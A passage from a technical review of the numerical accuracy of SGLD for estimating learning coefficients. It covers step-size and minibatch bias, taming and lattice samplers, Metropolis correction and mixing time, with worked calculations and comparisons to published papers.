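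When escapes are common, the surviving runs can be misleading. Hutzenthaler and colleagues show this for an equation with a cubic drift, noise proportional to x, and a known exact answer. At each noise level they computed ten averages, each over 100,000 runs of 1,000 steps. At one noise level, five of the averages were NaN and the other five were between 0.51 and 0.55, but the exact value was 1.54. At a somewhat lower noise level, all ten were finite and between 0.67 and 0.73, but the exact value was 1.24. Agreement among finite averages is therefore not evidence that the step size is small enough. The same concern applies to learning coefficients, because in the deep linear network benchmark many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was near zero.

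### What the remedies do to the target

**Taming** replaces the drift with one that grows more slowly and approaches the original as the step size goes to zero. *Some aspects of robustness in modern Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) reviews the technique. In the notation used here, Lytras and colleagues replace the loss gradient ∇L with

∇L/(1 + √(εnβ/2) ‖∇L‖)

and leave a linear pull unchanged. However steep the loss becomes, its contribution to one step cannot exceed √(εnβ/2).

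This also weakens the drift where the chain was already stable. For a quadratic loss in many dimensions, the relative increase in λ̂ is about

√(ε × trace of the Hessian/2).

In the earlier example with 10,000 directions of curvature 1, at ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷, taming adds an error of about 5%, while the ordinary step-size error is 0.9%. The taming error shrinks only as √ε, so reducing the step size removes it slowly.

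Lytras and colleagues prove that the Wasserstein error of their scheme is at most of order ε^(1/4), with constants that in general grow exponentially with the inverse temperature. Their theorem requires the curvature of U to be bounded below and U to be strongly convex outside a bounded region. The crossing x²y² with a Gaussian pull meets neither condition, because its curvature decreases without bound along the diagonal. Lytras and colleagues recommend adding a higher-order penalty to such losses, but this changes the target whatever the step size.

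Two other papers bound the KL error of tamed samplers. *kTULA* (2025) covers the full-gradient case, and *A modified tamed scheme for stochastic differential equations with superlinear drifts* (2025) extends taming to SGLD.

Clipping caps the gradient at a threshold. Lytras and colleagues object that, once active, clipping changes the drift by an amount that does not shrink with the step size. This is true of a fixed threshold, but Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, use a gradient threshold that rises as the step size shrinks. They cap the distance the drift can move each coordinate in one step at √ε, which is one standard deviation of the injected noise.

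With exact gradients, this cap hardly affects the target. At ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and nβ = 72,382, it acts on a quadratic with curvature 1 only at points more than 10 standard deviations from the minimum. On x⁴ it acts beyond |x| = 0.21, where the target density is e^(−151) times its peak. With minibatches the cap can act more often, and a clipped gradient estimate is generally biased even if the unclipped estimate was unbiased.

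**Lattice steps** bound the whole move, including the noise. Duffield, Aifer and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations*, replace the Gaussian increment with a random step on a grid. In the two-valued version, each coordinate moves by exactly +√ε or −√ε, with probabilities

½ ∓ (√ε/4) ∂U/∂w_i.

The average move is the same as in ULA, and the mean squared move is exactly ε. A coordinate moves at most k√ε in k steps, so it cannot grow faster than linearly in k.

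For a quadratic direction aligned with a coordinate axis, the stationary variance is then exactly 1/h, whereas ULA's is larger. The sampler's move probabilities lie between 0 and 1 only while |∂U/∂w_i| ≤ 2/√ε. When the gradient is larger, the sampler clips them to 0 and 1, which changes the average move. Duffield and colleagues prove that averages at a fixed time have an error proportional to ε, but only for test functions with bounded derivatives, so the result doesn't cover the loss x⁴.

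Mensch and colleagues extend the lattice sampler to minibatches. Its move probabilities are linear in the gradient, so unbiased gradient noise averages out of each coordinate's own move and affects only the correlations between coordinates. In a 50-dimensional linear regression, SGLD's error in the posterior covariance grew sharply as the step size increased, while the lattice sampler stayed stable at every batch size. They acknowledge that clipping the probabilities can bias the result but saw no serious effect. They tested the sampler on regression and classification, not on estimating λ̂, so the accuracy of λ̂ under this scheme is still unknown.

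**Implicit steps** use the slope at the end of the step instead of the start. Mattingly and colleagues prove that suitable versions keep the Lyapunov condition, but each step requires solving an equation in all the parameters, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network.

**Restricting the chain to a bounded region** prevents it from reaching distant parameters. A sampler that rejects every step out of a ball around w* approximates π restricted to that ball. This changes the target distribution, but the new target is closer to the setting of the theorems about λ, which use a bounded neighbourhood. The gradient of any polynomial loss is also Lipschitz on the ball. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that convergence proofs may be possible in this setting, but point out that such proofs would not explain their own results, because they did not restrict their chains to a bounded region.

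The radius of the ball limits the step size ε. For x²y² at nβ = 72,382, with a ball of radius 1 around the point where the two valleys cross, both valleys are stable throughout the ball only if ε is below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

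## What does minibatch noise add?

The calculations so far used exact gradients. With minibatches, SGLD still converges to the target if its step size shrinks in the right way. Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, summarize a proof by Teh, Thiery and Vollmer that the average over the chain, with each sample weighted by its step size, converges to the average under π. The steps ε_k have to satisfy

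ε_k → 0 and Σ ε_k = ∞.

Shrinking the step sizes ε_k to zero removes the errors from discrete steps and minibatch noise, and making Σ ε_k infinite gives the chain unlimited diffusion time. Welling and Teh also required Σ ε_k² to be finite, but the schedule that converges fastest violates this. Its steps are proportional to k^(−1/3), and its error after K steps is of order K^(−1/3). The error of ordinary Monte Carlo averages falls as K^(−1/2), so one more correct digit takes 1,000 times as many steps with SGLD, compared with 100 times as many with ordinary Monte Carlo.

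With a fixed step, a bias of order ε remains however long the chain runs. Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps by

constant × (ε² + 1/(Kε)),

where the first term is the squared bias and the second comes from the finite length of the run. The best fixed step is again of order K^(−1/3), and so is the resulting error. Shrinking the steps therefore gives no better rate than choosing the right fixed step in advance. The leading bias contains ULA's term plus one that depends on the covariance of the minibatch gradient. These proofs need growth conditions of the kind that deep linear networks violate.

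For strongly convex U, Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, bound the distance between the chain's stationary distribution and the target:

√h_min · W₂ ≤ 6ε h_max √d + min(εσ₄²/4, √ε σ₂).

σ₂ is the root-mean-square error of the minibatch estimate of ∇U, and σ₄ is the fourth root of the mean fourth power of that error. The bound is linear in ε if σ₄ is finite. If only σ₂ is known, √ε is the best possible order. Paulin and Whalley show this with a gradient error that is almost always zero and very rarely enormous. On a quadratic loss, the expected λ̂ depends on the noise only through its variance, so such spikes do not change it. But if a few training examples have enormous gradients, a run may end before it draws any of them, so its estimate omits their effect.

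### The extra variance in a quadratic direction

Consider one direction with loss curvature a, so that h = nβa + γ. Let C be the variance, across individual examples, of the derivative of the loss along that direction. With b independently drawn examples, the minibatch adds ε²(nβ)²C/(4b) to the variance at each step, on top of the injected ε. The total is ε(1 + r), with

r = ε(nβ)²C/(4b),

and the chain's variance settles at

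(1 + r) / (h(1 − εh/4)).

The factor containing εh/4 is ULA's step-size error. *The True Cost of SGLD* (Nagapetyan, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) derives an equivalent formula for a Gaussian model. The mean is exact there at every stable step size, so only the spread is wrong. If each batch contains no repeated examples, C is multiplied by (n − b)/(n − 1), which hardly matters for small batches.

The values in the table are for a million examples (nβ = 72,382), with b = 500, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, a weak pull and C = a.

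| Curvature a | Excess from the finite step | Excess from minibatch noise, r | Contribution to λ̂ (correct value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0009% | 0.13% | 0.501 |
| 1 | 0.09% | 13% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.9% | 130% | 1.17 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,300% | 7.75 |

In every row the minibatch error is about 145 times the step-size error. The ratio is nβC/(ab), so with C = a the errors are equal only when the batch reaches nβ, about 72,000 examples. Sekkat and Stoltz (2023), in *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics*, similarly conclude that for ordinary Bayesian posteriors, where β = 1, the minibatch term dominates unless the batch contains nearly the whole dataset.

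Adding up the directions gives a total excess in λ̂ of about

(ε(nβ)²/(8b)) × (trace of the gradient covariance).

For a quadratic loss with a weak pull and small steps, this holds even if the gradient covariance and the Hessian have different eigenvectors. The trace of the gradient covariance is easy to measure because it equals the mean squared length of the per-example gradients minus the squared length of their mean. At the settings in the table, each unit of the trace adds 0.065 to λ̂. If the trace falls from 1,000 to 500 between two checkpoints of a network, λ̂ falls by about 33 even if λ stays the same.

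### When SGLD behaves like SGD

SGLD without the injected noise is ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate εnβ/2. If a user keeps this learning rate fixed as the dataset grows, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/(nβ), and so does the injected variance per step. The minibatch noise does not shrink. In a quadratic direction it contributes a variance of

(learning rate) × C/(2ab),

which does not depend on n, while the target variance 1/(nβa) goes to zero.

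Brosse, Moulines and Durmus analysed this regime for β = 1 in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2018). They assumed a step size proportional to 1/n, the usual choice in practice, a strongly convex U, and a convex loss for each example. The Wasserstein distance between the stationary distributions of SGLD and SGD is then at most of order √(d/n). But in Bayesian linear regression, the distance between SGLD's distribution and the posterior stays above a positive constant as n grows. They also ran a logistic regression with two parameters on up to 100,000 examples. The distance from the chain's average to the best parameters fell as 1/n with full gradients, but levelled off with SGLD and SGD.

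For the chain in the table, which has a learning rate of 0.0018, r reaches 1 at a curvature of about 7.6. In directions with higher curvature, more than half of the chain's variance comes from the minibatches. The contribution of those directions to λ̂ therefore mostly reflects gradient noise and changes with the batch size and the step size.

### Which directions the noise heats

Minibatch noise rarely has the same variance in every direction and at every point. If it did, r would be the same everywhere, the chain would behave like one at a temperature 1 + r times as high, and dividing λ̂ by 1 + r would correct it. When the model can represent the true distribution and the loss is the negative log-probability, the covariance of the per-example gradients at the best parameters equals the Hessian, which is why C = a in the table. The noise then raises the effective temperature in each direction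 in proportion to the curvature, so no single effective temperature describes the result.

*Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the form of the noise matters by adding artificial gradient noise to ten-dimensional targets. On an ill-conditioned Gaussian, SGLD's squared bias in the second moments, relative to their variance, was 0.03 when the noise was equal in all directions, 0.18 when it differed between coordinates, and 0.33 when it varied with position. The pattern was less regular on a funnel-shaped target, where noise that differed between coordinates gave a smaller bias (0.06) than equal noise (0.14).

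If the model cannot represent the true distribution, C and a can differ widely. A direction with curvature 0.001 but C = 1 has the same 13% excess as the direction with curvature 1 in the table. In *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026) compared several theories for tuning SGD so that its spread matches a chosen covariance. On the Boston housing data, which a linear model fits poorly, the theory that assumes the linear model is correct missed the chosen covariance by a factor of more than ten million. Their own theory, which does not assume this, had a relative error of about 0.35.

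At a degenerate minimum the noise can vanish along with the curvature, even when the labels are noisy. Suppose a model with one parameter x predicts x²z from an input z, while the label is pure noise e. Both z and e have variance 1. The loss on one example is ½(x²z − e)², and its average exceeds the minimum by x⁴/2, so λ = 1/4. The derivative on one example is

2xz(x²z − e),

which is zero at x = 0 for every example. Near the minimum C is about 4x², and the curvature, 6x², shrinks at the same rate.

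The quadratic formula for r does not apply to this loss, but a similar balance does. Once the chain has settled, the mean of x² is constant, so the inward drift must cancel the spreading from both sources of noise. For small steps and a loss proportional to x⁴ this gives an excess in λ̂ of

ε(nβ)² E[C]/(16b).

At the settings in the table, x² averages 0.0018, C averages 0.007, and the excess is 0.0002. That is 0.09% of the correct value, compared with 13% for a quadratic direction of curvature 1. As with the step-size error, the bias from minibatch noise therefore comes mainly from the stiff directions, and the degenerate ones contribute little.

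### When the labels contain no noise

If a model fits every training example exactly, every per-example gradient is zero at the minimum, so C is zero there too. It grows as the chain moves away. Wang and colleagues describe this growth by expanding each example's loss to second order. The average gradient covariance along the chain is then

C(w*) + average over examples of (H_i − H)Σ(H_i − H),

where H_i is the Hessian of example i's loss, H is the average Hessian and Σ is the chain's covariance. They tested the theory on SGD with a very small tanh network, which had hidden layers of 2 and 3 units. Its predictions of the chain's covariance stayed accurate at learning rates where the usual continuous-time approximation had failed. Their error bounds assume convexity, however. The second-order expansion is also incomplete at a degenerate minimum. For the x²z model it captures the growth of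 the noise, but it omits the restoring force from x⁴ because the average Hessian is zero.

Linear regression with Gaussian inputs shows how much label noise matters. If the loss is half the squared error and the labels have noise variance σ², the average gradient covariance is

σ²H + tr(HΣ)H + HΣH.

Wang and colleagues attribute this formula to Ziyin and co-workers. When the chain is close to its target, Σ is about H⁻¹/(nβ), and the covariance becomes

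(σ² + (d + 1)/(nβ)) H.

With 10 parameters and the settings in the table, removing label noise of variance 1 lowers the excess at curvature 1 from 13% to 0.002%. With 10,000 parameters, it lowers the excess from about 15% to about 2%.

A benchmark with noiseless labels therefore hides most of the minibatch bias. Lau and colleagues added no label noise in their deep linear network tests, so their accurate estimates there are weak evidence about λ̂ on real data, which no model of reasonable size fits exactly. Similarly, Hitchcock and Hoogland's results on deep linear networks support using SGLD on noisy data only to the extent that the labels were noisy.

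### Reducing the noise

Smaller steps and larger batches both reduce r. Several other methods change the algorithm.

**Control variates** subtract each example's gradient at a fixed reference point from its gradient at the current point, and add back the full gradient at the reference point. Nagapetyan et al. and Brosse et al. both recommend them, with the minimum as the reference point. An estimate of λ already starts from w*, so control variates add one full gradient at the start and one minibatch gradient per step. In linear regression, the subtraction removes the label noise completely. In the x²z model it changes nothing, because every gradient at x = 0 is already zero. Control variates also become less effective as the chain moves along a valley of minima, because the gradients at w* become less similar to the current ones.

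Reducing the injected noise can compensate for the minibatch noise. Vollmer and colleagues propose a version of SGLD that removes the minibatch bias to first order in ε. It needs an estimate of the gradient covariance, and it can't work in a direction where r exceeds 1, because the minibatch noise alone is too large there.

Adaptive Langevin dynamics gives the chain momentum and a friction that adjusts to the noise. Sekkat and Stoltz prove that the remaining minibatch bias is proportional to how much the gradient covariance C varies over the target distribution, so the bias disappears if C is constant. In their numerical examples, the covariance could vary substantially, but the method still reduced the bias considerably. A degenerate minimum is an unfavourable case, since C in the x²z model varies from zero upwards within the region the chain explores.

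**Shuffling** means going through the whole dataset in random order before reusing any example. At a fixed w, the gradient errors of all the batches in one pass add up to zero. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient sampling methods via Gaussian convolution inequalities*, note that with shuffled batches, the bias of a sampler with momentum shrinks as the square of the step size instead of linearly. But the errors cancel only if the first batches of a pass still affect the chain's position when it reaches the last ones. With a million examples and batches of 500, one pass takes 2,000 steps. At the settings in the table, the effect of a batch fades in about 550 steps in a direction of curvature 1, so little of the error cancels. Shuffling would help mainly where the curvature is below about 0.3, and minibatch noise is already small there when C = a.

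### Does subsampling save computation?

A minibatch step is cheap, but minibatch noise forces the step size down. For a single quadratic direction the trade-off is easy to calculate. Let q be the relative excess in λ̂ that a user will tolerate. For small q the two errors add up to

q ≈ (εh/4)(1 + nβC/(ab)).

The chain needs 1/(εh) steps to reduce the initial error in its variance by a factor of e, and each step uses b examples. The number of examples needed is therefore about

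(b + nβC/a)/(4q).

When C = a, the number of examples needed hardly depends on b as long as b is well below nβ. For an ordinary posterior, where β = 1, it is about n/(4q). A chain with full gradients needs the same number, so subsampling saves nothing. When β = 1/log n, small batches need only nβ/(4q). For a dataset of a million examples and a tolerance of 1%, that is 1.8 million examples instead of 25 million with full gradients, a reduction by a factor of log n, or about 14. Noiseless labels make the saving much larger, because nβC/a is then only about d + 1.

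Nagapetyan and colleagues had already concluded that for β = 1 the computation needed to reach a given accuracy is roughly the same for all batch sizes. Their argument compared upper bounds on the error, so it left open whether small batches do better than the bounds guarantee. Pillai, Smith and Zaman (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, addressed this with lower bounds for one-parameter exponential families. They compare a dataset with a slightly reweighted copy of it. The two posteriors are far apart in total variation, the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. However, a chain that has drawn far fewer than n examples in total behaves almost identically on both datasets, so it must be wrong on at least one of them. A second theorem shows that SGLD is also not much more efficient than the full-gradient version in runs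 that use every example many times.

The first theorem allows the starting point and the step size to depend on n but not on the data. A chain that starts at a trained network doesn't meet this condition, because training used the whole dataset. But the quadratic calculation starts at the minimum, and for β = 1 it also requires on the order of n examples.

In *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), two of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, dispute its conclusion. They attribute it to bounds that were not sharp, and find that SGLD needs less computation in most cases. They assume that the gradient of each example's loss is Lipschitz and pulls inward at a minimum rate, and they estimate the average of a Lipschitz function from many independent chains. Let τ be the allowed root-mean-square error. For batches much smaller than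 the dataset, the computation required, up to constants and logarithms, is as follows.

| Dataset size | Full gradients | SGLD | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| n < 1/τ | τ⁻³ | τ⁻⁴/n | Full gradients |
| 1/τ < n < 1/τ² | τ⁻³ | τ⁻⁴/n | SGLD |
| n > 1/τ² | n/τ | τ⁻² | SGLD |

None of the table's computation figures for SGLD depends on the batch size b, so the two papers agree on this point for small batches. In the new analysis, the batch size matters once b exceeds about 1/τ.

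The disagreement with Pillai and colleagues comes mostly from the choice of accuracy criterion. Majka and colleagues keep the allowed error τ fixed as n grows, although the posterior narrows. In their experiments the posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.12/√n, and τ is 0.001. For the average of sin x with batches of 50, SGLD needed about five times as much computation as full gradients at n = 100, about 40% less at n = 1,000, and about 16,000 times less at n = 10⁷. But at n = 10⁷ the posterior's standard deviation is only 0.00004, so the allowed error is 26 times the posterior's width, and a chain can meet it with a spread many times too large. Pillai and colleagues measure error in total variation, which is large whenever the centre or the spread is wrong by a sizeable fraction of the posterior's width.

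The learning coefficient needs the stricter kind of accuracy because, on a quadratic loss, λ̂ measures the chain's spread relative to the target's. It also averages the loss, which is not Lipschitz. Majka and colleagues tested x², which their theory does not cover, and again found a large advantage for SGLD on big datasets. However, at n = 1,000 the posterior variance was 0.000014 and the allowed error was still 0.001, so the test cannot show whether SGLD gets the variance right.

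A different algorithm would not necessarily do better with the same noisy gradients. Ou and Wang (2026), in *Tight Sampling Complexity with Stochastic Gradient Oracles in Fixed Dimensions*, consider all algorithms that sample from strongly convex U using unbiased gradients of variance at most σ². In a fixed dimension, the number of gradients that the best algorithm needs in the worst case is of order

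log(1 + κ) + σ²/(h_min τ),

where τ is now the allowed error in total variation. In a single quadratic direction, a minibatch gradient has σ² = (nβ)²C/b. Multiplying the second term by b gives nβC/(aτ) examples, which has the same form as the SGLD cost above and again does not depend on b. The worst case includes noise with rare, very large errors. Ou and Wang cite other work in which the cost grows only polylogarithmically with the required accuracy when the noise has light tails.

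For estimating λ, these results favour batches larger than a few hundred examples when the hardware can process them in parallel. Raising b from 500 to 5,000 and ε from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ leaves r unchanged. The chain then covers the same diffusion time in a tenth of the steps while processing the same number of examples. The step-size error at curvature 1 rises from 0.09% to 0.9%, still far below the 13% from minibatch noise.

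## What is lost without the Metropolis correction?

SGLD omits the accept–reject test, the classical remedy for a biased stationary distribution. In *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, Chok (2026) describes this test as converting numerical error into rejections.

### The accept–reject rule

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) treats each ULA step as a proposal. From the current point x, it does the following:

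1. Propose the point y that one ULA step reaches.
2. Compute R = π(y) q(x|y) / (π(x) q(y|x)), where q(y|x) ∝ exp(−‖y − x − (ε/2)∇log π(x)‖²/(2ε)) is the density of proposing y from x.
3. Move to y with probability min(1, R). Otherwise stay at x and count x again as a sample.

For example, suppose U = x²/2, ε = 1 and the chain is at x = 1. The drift moves it to 0.5, and if the noise then adds 1.5, the proposal is y = 2. The target density at 2 is 0.223 times the density at 1. But the reverse proposal is 3.08 times as likely as the forward one, because the drift from 2 leads exactly to 1 and the noise only has to be zero, its most likely value. So R = 0.223 × 3.08 = 0.69. The chain moves to 2 with probability 69% and otherwise stays at 1, which is recorded again.

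In any quadratic direction the ratio simplifies to

R = exp(εh²(x² − y²)/8).

MALA therefore accepts every move towards the minimum and rejects some of the moves away from it. In the example, ULA settles at a variance of 1.33, and the rejections bring this down to exactly 1.

Under the Metropolis rule, the probability flow from x to y is the smaller of π(x)q(y|x) and π(y)q(x|y). Swapping x and y doesn't change this value, so the flows between every pair of points cancel and π is stationary. This holds at every step size, even for the potential x⁴, where ULA has no stationary distribution.

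For a single quadratic direction, the average acceptance rate of the settled chain has an exact formula:

(2/π) arctan(8/(εh)^(3/2)).

MALA accepts 92% of its proposals at εh = 1 and still accepts half at εh = 4, where ULA becomes unstable.

### What the correction does not fix

Having the right stationary distribution does not by itself imply that a chain converges to it (*Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems*, 2025), and a chain that does converge can take far too long. When the steps are small, MALA accepts nearly every proposal and moves just like ULA, so it needs the same diffusion time to become independent of its starting point.

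Rejections can also trap the chain. On the crossing x²y² with nβ = 72,382, the valley along the x-axis narrows as x grows. For a chain at x = 1, one standard deviation from the valley floor, the drift with ε = 10⁻³ overshoots the floor by about 70 standard deviations. For motion across the valley alone, MALA accepts about one proposal in 600 million. The chain stays where it is, and a user could mistake its constant recorded loss for equilibrium.

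With full gradients, the accept–reject step often takes no more work than computing the gradient, and MALA can use larger steps than ULA (Nemeth and Fearnhead, 2019, *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*). How much faster MALA explores depends on the accuracy required. With 10,000 directions of equal curvature, MALA explores fastest at εh = 0.13, where it accepts about 57% of proposals, the optimal rate found by Roberts and Rosenthal. ULA needs εh below 0.04 to keep the error in λ̂ under 1%. After allowing for rejections, MALA explores about 1.8 times as fast as ULA at this tolerance and about 18 times as fast at a tolerance of 0.1%.

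### Why the test does not combine well with minibatches

The ratio R contains nβ(L_n(x) − L_n(y)), a sum over the whole dataset. With a million examples and batches of 500, one Metropolis test uses as many examples as 2,000 SGLD steps.

Estimating the loss difference from a minibatch is cheaper but very noisy. For a typical step, the variance of the estimated log R is about

V = (ε(nβ)²/b) × (trace of the gradient covariance).

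At the settings used earlier for minibatch noise (a million examples, b = 500, ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸), each unit of the trace adds 0.52 to V. A trace of 1,000 gives log R a standard deviation of 23, which makes the test useless. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 would take a batch of more than 200,000 examples.

Keeping errors in the acceptance ratio small at each step doesn't guarantee a small error overall. Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Exact Minibatch Metropolis-Hastings*, prove that for any inexact minibatch test that keeps no memory of earlier steps, there is a target on which the chain's stationary distribution is arbitrarily far from the correct one. Their construction is a random walk along a line that should be equally likely to step either way. A slight preference for one direction at each position compounds along the line, so the total error grows with the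 line's length. This is a worst case and doesn't show that the error is large on a typical problem.

Suppose instead that the test uses the exact loss, and that q uses the gradient of the minibatch that produced the proposal. The minibatch's gradient error pushes the chain in the same direction on both the forward and reverse moves, so the injected noise has to overcome both pushes to bring the chain back. For small steps, the average acceptance rate is about 2Φ(−√V/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a trace of 1,000 at the settings above, the rate is roughly 10⁻³⁰.

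On a quadratic loss, the minibatch bias in λ̂ without correction is V/8. The acceptance rate is 62% when V = 1, where this bias is only 0.125. Even at an acceptance rate of 1%, the uncorrected bias is about 3.3. For networks whose λ is in the hundreds, this test is therefore practical only when the uncorrected bias is already very small relative to λ.

Averaging q over all possible minibatches would make the reverse move much more likely, but nobody can compute that average for a large dataset. Zou, Xu and Gu (2020), in *Faster Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics for Non-Log-Concave Sampling*, use a chain based on this average only to prove that SGLD converges, and call the chain practically intractable.

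Adding momentum can make the reverse move impossible. *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* (Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin, 2021) proves this for the usual form of stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which updates the momentum and then uses the new momentum to move the parameters. Retracing a step would require the old and new momentum to be equal, which has probability zero. The acceptance probability is therefore zero at every step size, so it cannot be used to measure error. SGLD does not have this problem because its Gaussian noise can in principle produce any reverse move.

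### Attempts at an exact minibatch correction

One approach is to run the Metropolis test less often. Zhang, Cooper and De Sa (2020), in *AMAGOLD*, modify SGHMC so that its steps are symmetric in time. Their algorithm takes T minibatch steps, adding up the energy changes, and then accepts or rejects the whole block with one pass over the data. Its stationary distribution is exactly π at a fixed step size. They also bound how much slower it converges than the full-gradient version, but the bound weakens exponentially as T times the gradient variance grows.

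This makes it hard to spread the test's computation over many steps. With a million examples and batches of 500, it takes T = 2,000 steps to process as many examples as one test does. The noise in log R accumulates over all those steps, so each step has to be correspondingly less noisy.

The published experiments with AMAGOLD are small. They consist of logistic regressions on 690 and 270 examples, and a two-layer network trained on 60,000 examples with batches of 2,000. At the default of T = 10, each Metropolis test on the network uses three times as many examples as the ten steps before it. The corrected sampler had a test error of about 3.6% on the network at all four settings, whereas SGHMC's error rose to about 90% at the two settings with low friction. The correction protected against bad settings, although test error does not measure how accurately the chain samples π.

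Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin also postpone the Metropolis test, using an integrator whose steps can be reversed. They suggest, for example, ten passes over the data with minibatch gradients, followed by one pass for the test. On ResNet-20, an image classifier, the acceptance probability was close to 1 only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, far below what practitioners normally use.

TunaMH, the algorithm in the paper on exact minibatch tests, changes the test instead. It draws a random number of examples at each step and adjusts the acceptance rule so that π remains exactly stationary. For this it needs a bound on how much each example's loss can change between x and y. If C is the sum of the examples' maximum rates of change and M is the distance moved, any exact test in its class needs on the order of

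C²M² + CM

examples per step to guarantee nearly the convergence rate of the full test on every target that satisfies the bounds. TunaMH achieves this order.

The requirement is severe for a neural network. If each example's loss changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, then with a million parameters and the settings above, C²M² is about 260 million, while the dataset has only a million examples. In practice, TunaMH can use much smaller batches than its guarantee requires. In a logistic regression with 50 features, it averaged 504 examples per step and converged faster than the alternatives, even though the convergence rate guaranteed by the theorem at that setting was less than e^(−100,000) times the full test's rate. However, these experiments used random-walk proposals, which need no gradients, whereas MALA's proposals would still need full gradients at both x and y. *Between Randomness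 and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that TunaMH's theoretical advantage is hard to realize because its batch size changes at every step, which prevents efficient reuse of memory.

A better design may gain little. In *No Free Lunch for Approximate MCMC*, Johndrow, Pillai and Smith (2020) show that for a broad class of reversible subsampling chains, either subsampling reduces total computation by at most a factor of about log n, the stationary distribution is far from the posterior, or precomputed summaries of the data already nearly determine the posterior. Their main examples are regression models at β = 1, so the result does not directly cover degenerate minima at β = 1/log n.

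### SGLD compared with MALA

Since SGLD has no exactness guarantee, Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, compared it with MALA. They used a ReLU network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 20 units and ten outputs, which was small enough for full gradients. They drew w* at random, used it to generate labels without noise, and localized both samplers around it. Both samplers used a step size of 10⁻⁵ and β = 1/log n, and SGLD used batches of 32 and γ = 1. For datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two estimates of λ agreed closely, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

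The agreement is evidence that step-size error and minibatch noise together had little effect on λ̂ in this network. But the noiseless labels made it an easy test for SGLD. If the labels had been as noisy as the likelihood assumes, the quadratic formula predicts that a direction with curvature 1 would contribute about seven times too much to SGLD's estimate at n = 100,000.

Agreement between the two chains also does not mean that either had mixed. If both start at w* and take the same number of steps of the same size, they cover the same diffusion time and can underestimate λ by the same amount. For example, with n = 1,000 and γ = 1, a direction with loss curvature 0.01 would reach only 22% of its target variance after 10,000 steps, with or without the correction. Furman and Lau do not give the number of steps in their description of the comparison, and there is no theoretical value of λ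 for this network to check the estimates against.

A more demanding comparison would add label noise, start the MALA chains at several different points and run them much longer than SGLD.

### Acceptance probability as a gauge

Lau and colleagues consider an accept–reject test ineffective or inefficient for SGLD, but they still recommend computing the acceptance probability and choosing a step size that keeps its average between 0.9 and 0.95. Because the chain moves regardless of this probability, computing it on one step in twenty is enough.

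The published instructions for adjusting the step size are reversed, giving a larger step when the acceptance probability is below this range and a smaller one when it is above. A low acceptance probability means the steps are too large, so the step size should go down. Above the range, a larger step would save computation. The published formula for q also assumes a drift of ε and a noise variance of 2ε, so users of the SGLD update given earlier should replace ε with ε/2 in the formula.

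*Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) gives a similar rule: ULA is accurate enough without the correction when the acceptance rate is above about 90%. ULA's accuracy at a given acceptance rate depends on the number of curved directions. The table assumes exact gradients and equal curvatures.

| Curved directions | εh at 90% acceptance | Excess in λ̂ from the finite step |
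|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.047 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.25% |

The rule is unreliable for toy models with a few parameters and fairly strict for large networks. The acceptance rate depends on the sum of the cubes of the curvatures, so if the curvatures are unequal, the stiffest directions largely determine it.

However, the acceptance probability hardly responds to minibatch noise. MALA's formula uses the same loss at both ends of a step, so it measures how well the step follows that loss, not how far the minibatch gradient is from the full gradient. With the minibatch settings above, 10,000 directions of curvature 1, and C = 1, the acceptance probability is above 99.7% even though minibatch noise makes λ̂ 13% too high.

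A high acceptance probability does not mean that the chain has run long enough, so convergence needs separate checks. A smaller step size raises the acceptance probability but shortens the diffusion time for the same number of steps.

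## How long does mixing take in flat directions?

Even with exact gradients and an accept–reject step, a chain that starts at w* needs time to spread out, and it can take tens of thousands of times longer along a flat direction than along a curved one.

### The rescaling argument

Suppose the loss is x^(2k) in one direction and the pull towards w* is negligible. The Langevin diffusion is then

dx = −k nβ x^(2k−1) dt + dB.

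Now measure distance in units of (nβ)^(−1/(2k)) and time in units of (nβ)^(−1/k). With x = (nβ)^(−1/(2k)) y and t = (nβ)^(−1/k) s, the equation becomes

dy = −k y^(2k−1) ds + dB,

which does not contain nβ. The variable y forgets its starting point in a time of order one, so x needs a diffusion time of order (nβ)^(−1/k). Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, uses the same change of variables to separate the fast motion across a valley of minima from the slow motion along it.

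Brownian motion takes a time of about r² to cover a distance r. The target's width is of order (nβ)^(−1/(2k)), so the relaxation time is of order (nβ)^(−1/k). A higher power of x makes the target wider, so the chain takes longer to cross it.

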